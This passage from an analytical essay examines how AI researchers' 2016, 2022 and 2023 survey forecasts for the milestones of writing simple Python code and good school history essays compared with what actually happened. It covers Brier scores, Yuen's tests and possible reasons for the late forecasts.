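*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 guide for educators, also describes detectors as quite effective on unedited chatbot output. It recounts a University of Reading experiment in which researchers mixed ChatGPT's exam answers with those of real students. Markers graded ChatGPT's answers as high as the students' or higher, and almost never flagged them.

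*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* provides the best figure for false alarms. GPTZero rated 2.7% of essays from the 2021–2022 application round as more likely AI than human, although applicants wrote them before ChatGPT existed. In the 2023–2024 round, the share was 12.3%. For essays known to be entirely AI-generated, GPTZero's median estimate of the chance that a human wrote them was 1%.

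An error rate of 2.7% is low, but in a school it would still lead to false accusations. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and the detector caught all of them. It would also flag about 24 of the 900 honest essays, so roughly one accusation in five would be false. The error rate comes from adults' application essays, and the rate for high-school history essays could differ.

The argument for considering AI-text detectors is that a teacher who uses one may refuse to grade the essay. Turnitin and similar companies have added AI detection to their plagiarism software, so many schools now check for both at once. On this view, the respondents meant an essay that a student could hand in without being caught, and unedited chatbot text often no longer meets that standard.

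Even on the strict reading, it makes more sense to leave out AI-text detectors, because the question asked about plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 looked for copying. If AI-text detectors counted, ChatGPT could have met the milestone in December 2022 and stopped meeting it a month later, when GPTZero appeared, without its essays getting any worse. The result would depend on whether detection software was keeping up with writing software, which few respondents can have been thinking about.

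If they did count, the milestone would have no clear date. The detectors' results on raw text wouldn't settle whether it had been met, because a well-funded lab could train a model specifically to get past them. Marks for ordinary chatbot essays don't show whether the lab could do so within a year while keeping the grades high.

### The 2016 forecasts against 2022 and 2023

If the milestone is read loosely, the best date is 2022, when ChatGPT could write a competent school essay on request, though not always one that deserved an A. If it is read strictly, 2023 is the safer date, because GPT-4 was the first public system to receive several A grades. Those grades were for college essays in various subjects. The *Matura* results are for school history essays, but they involve models from 2024 onwards. That makes 2024 defensible if the evidence must match the milestone exactly, but it is hard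 to believe that GPT-4 could earn As at Harvard and not in a high-school history class.

The aggregate forecast from 2016 was that AI would reach this milestone at the start of 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release and slightly less than three years after GPT-4's in March 2023. As with the Python milestone, the researchers' forecast was too late, though the error was not large given their uncertainty. Their averaged curve put the probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2022 at roughly 40%.

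Alexander calls the same forecast "exactly right". He uses the raw median of seven years, which gives a date of mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4. But the raw median leaves out the half of respondents who got the fixed-years question, and their midpoint was 2036. The match with 2023 is therefore weak evidence that researchers in 2016 knew when AI would write good history essays.

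## What researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

The 2016 forecasts for the Python code and the essay were a few years too late on most readings, but the researchers surveyed that year did fairly well across all 32 milestones. The results were puzzling when AI Impacts repeated the questions.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored overall

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts that take the form of probabilities. Each task has a forecast probability p and an outcome o, which is 1 if AI met the task in time and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared gap between the two over all N tasks:

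B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average.

Levermore used the median answers from the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. He wrote six and a half years after the survey, but looked only at what researchers had expected within five and a half years, because a lab may need up to a year to build something feasible. By his count, AI had publicly met 10 of the 32 tasks, and the forecasts implied about 9. The Brier score was 0.19. Multiplying all the waiting times by 1.2 worsened it to 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 worsened it to 0.21. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gave 0.31. The researchers of 2016 seem to have had some idea of the general pace and of which tasks would come first, although he did the shuffle only once.

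The score looks less impressive next to a cruder forecast. Someone who guessed the overall rate of 31% (10 out of 32) and gave every task that same chance would have scored about 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

The overall score also depends on a few close verdicts, including the one on the essay. The median answers gave a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within seven. Levermore rounded down between those points, so he treated the forecast for five and a half years as 10%, where a smooth curve gives about 40%. He judged the essay milestone unmet, which added 0.01 to the sum of squared gaps between forecast and outcome. If he had judged it met, it would have added 0.81, and the overall score would have been about 0.21 instead of 0.19.

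Alexander simply counted how many forecasts were too early and how many were too late. He found six of each and concluded that the researchers had no consistent bias. The dates in his table give eight that were too early, one of them by only half a year, but this hardly affects his conclusion. He too relied on the raw medians.

Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. These opposite errors can balance out over the 32 tasks, so the forecasts can score well overall even if they were too late for the Python code and the essay.

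### The 2022 answers

The second wave ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, about a year after Codex and four months before ChatGPT, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016, but Alexander counts only 45 repeat respondents out of about 740.

In the 2022 survey, the raw median forecast was 2025 for both tasks. That was a year earlier than the 2016 median for the Python code and two years later for the essay.

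The aggregate forecast for simple Python code was later still. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at around 2027. The 2016 aggregate was mid-2024, so a year after Codex came out, researchers as a group placed the task about three years later than their predecessors had. The peer-reviewed version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published in October 2025, compares forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and finds that 15 had moved later.

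Alexander is scathing about this wave. By his count, AI had met nine of the 32 milestones by June 2023, all before the median dates forecast in 2022. That count proves little, because the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. His other figures are harder to dismiss. The median respondent had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met by the time they were. Even if all 32 tasks had carried odds that low, one would expect about three successes at most. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order.

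AI had already done some of the nine tasks when the survey opened. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a champion of the World Series of Poker. In the 2022 survey, the median forecast for when AI would play well enough to win that tournament was 2027.

### The 2023 answers

By October 2023 researchers had had almost a year with ChatGPT and seven months with GPT-4. Grace and colleagues again included every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. The aggregate forecasts for the 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, with twenty-one moving earlier and eleven later. The forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved much more, from 2060 to 2047. The wider pool of respondents probably had little to do with the changes, because where the organisers checked, researchers who had published at the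 original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

The forecast for simple Python code was among those that changed most. 80,000 Hours gives the new aggregate forecast as 2025, two years earlier than in the previous survey, and says AI could perhaps already do the task in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

The forecast date for a good history essay, by contrast, seems to have moved slightly later between 2022 and 2023, the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Grace and colleagues plot the aggregate forecasts from both surveys in their preprint without printing the years, but they sort the tasks on the chart by how much earlier each date became. Only eight of the old tasks on that chart rank below the essay. Eleven tasks moved later in all, and at most one of them can be on the separate chart for distant milestones, so at least ten are on this chart and the essay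 is almost certainly among them.

There was a fourth wave in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from 31 October 2025, lists its results as "coming soon".

### Whether the shifts are real

For each task, the preprint's appendix reports a version of Yuen's test, based on the respondents who named a year for a 50% chance. The test compares two averages after trimming off the highest and lowest answers. Trimming is necessary because some people answer "never", which the analysts enter as 100 million years. The analysts repeated the test on many random resamples of the answers to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

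| Change from 2022 to 2023 | Python code | History essay |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the trimmed average | 2.52 years | 1.24 years |
| Confidence interval | −0.65 to 5.69 | −0.22 to 2.69 |
| p-value | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| Drop minus the time between waves | about 1.3 years | about 0.1 years |

A p-value of 0.077 means that if opinion had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, so neither drop is significant by itself, and both intervals include zero. Opinion may still have changed, since the Python interval includes a drop of more than five years.

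The tests almost certainly compare years remaining, so a researcher who answered "2026" in both waves would show a drop without having changed their mind. The question asks for a number of years, and when someone wrote a calendar year such as 2033 in the 2023 survey, the analysts subtracted 2023 from it. For the question about machines that outperform humans at everything, the peer-reviewed version of the paper describes the same test as a comparison of "predicted time until" the event. The results also fit this reading, since only five of the 32 tasks show an increase in the tests, although eleven moved later by date.

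The two surveys were fourteen months apart, so the passage of time accounts for about 1.2 years of each drop. For the essay, that is practically the whole drop. For the Python code, a shift of about 1.3 years earlier remains, with an interval from roughly 1.8 years later to 4.5 years earlier.

Taken together, the 32 tests suggest that the forecasts changed. Seven have p-values below 0.05, whereas chance would produce one or two, and all seven show forecasts of fewer years. But the same correction applies to these results and would weaken several of them.

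### Why researchers put finished tasks in the future

Some respondents may have read the wording strictly and concluded that AI, including Codex, had not met the Python milestone, in which case neither 2025 nor 2027 was an obviously mistaken forecast. Respondents saw the full text, including the condition about examples of lists being sorted. But if that condition had strongly influenced them, the 2022 survey should have shown a later date for the Python code than for the essay, which has no comparable restriction, and the raw medians were the same. Respondents also had little time to study each clause, since the median time for the whole 2023 survey was 16 minutes, according to the organisers. AI Impacts tested questions by having people talk through their interpretation as they answered, which should catch serious misunderstandings but probably not a difference over how literally to take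 "given only".

A strict reading of the question might explain the essay forecast better in 2023. By then schools were using AI-text detectors, and a respondent who counted these as plagiarism detectors had a new reason to doubt that a chatbot's essay would pass. This is speculation, but it would explain why the forecast date did not move earlier after ChatGPT's release.

Alexander considers whether tasks that AI could already do worked as trick questions. A researcher who finds a solved problem on a list of future achievements may decide that they have misunderstood it, and give a date a few years away to be safe. He notes that a few respondents did answer zero, but doesn't say how many. To test this explanation, he looks at five other milestones that, in his judgement, ChatGPT was the first to meet. Nobody in the summer of 2022 could have thought AI had already met these, so they should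 not have seemed like trick questions. The median answers were still four, five, five, nine and ten years, while the actual wait was about four months.

This is a good test for 2022. Researchers gave late dates without any trick to confuse them, so confusion isn't needed to explain their three-year forecast for the Python code, though it may have contributed. The test doesn't cover 2023, when being asked whether AI could write a school essay may have seemed very odd.

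Alexander also suggests that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He compares this to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. If researchers had simply repeated the same distance, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median task's date moved three years later. The essay's date moved less than that, and the Python code's date moved slightly earlier. Researchers had clearly noticed that both tasks were closer, since the distance they gave shrank from seven years to three for the essay and from ten to three for the Python code.

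Respondents may still have answered "three years" out of habit. Alexander thinks respondents in both waves put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, which would explain why a task AI could already do and one it could not yet do well got the same answer. This is hard to check from the medians alone.

Researchers may also not have known what the newest systems could do. Someone who worked on computer vision or robot arms had little reason to try Codex in its first year. By October 2023 hardly anyone in the field can have missed ChatGPT, so forecasts should have fallen sharply if ignorance was the main problem. 80,000 Hours takes the general drop between the two surveys as a sign that language models surprised researchers as much as everyone else. The Python forecast fits that explanation, but the date for school essays barely moved, even though they were one of ChatGPT's best-known uses.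 Researchers who followed language models may have already expected good essays soon, which would leave less room for surprise, but then unfamiliarity can't explain why their date was still in the future.

The last suspect is the method. Under the fixed-years framing, the earliest date on offer is ten years away, so a researcher who thinks AI can already do the task has no direct way to say so. Suppose she is nearly sure, but leaves some room for having misjudged the task, and answers 90% for 10 years, 99% for 20 and almost 100% for 50. The analysts then fit a gamma curve to these answers. With a shape of k = 1, the curve has the simple form

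F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ)

To give 90% at 10 years, e^(−10/θ) must equal 0.1, which makes θ = 10/ln 10, or about 4.34. The same curve gives 1 − 0.1² = 99% at 20 years and 99.999% at 50, so it fits all three answers. It reaches 50% at

t = θ · ln 2 ≈ 3.0 years

The curve turns her doubt about whether AI can do the task into a delay. It gives only a 21% chance after one year, although she may believe that the task is feasible today. Answering 100% three times would not help, because those answers don't determine when in the first ten years the curve should rise. Every gamma curve also starts from zero, so even someone in the other half of the sample who answers "zero years" gets a curve that gives a 0% chance that the task is feasible at the time of the survey.

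This could push the aggregate forecasts later, but not the raw medians, which come from people who were free to write zero. In 2022 the raw median for both tasks was 2025, so the median respondent did expect to wait about three years. The example also can't explain the 2022 aggregate for the Python code, which was 2027. If every respondent had answered 90%, 99% and almost 100%, the aggregate would have been mid-2025, so a good number of them must have thought the task was still some years off.

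The 2023 aggregate of 2025, by contrast, is at most a little over two years after the survey. If everyone in the fixed-years half had given the answers in the example, their curves would be at 37% after two years, and the average could reach 50% by then only if the other half's curves were at 63%. The date therefore suggests that many researchers in 2023 thought a lab could already produce the Python code, or would be able to very soon.
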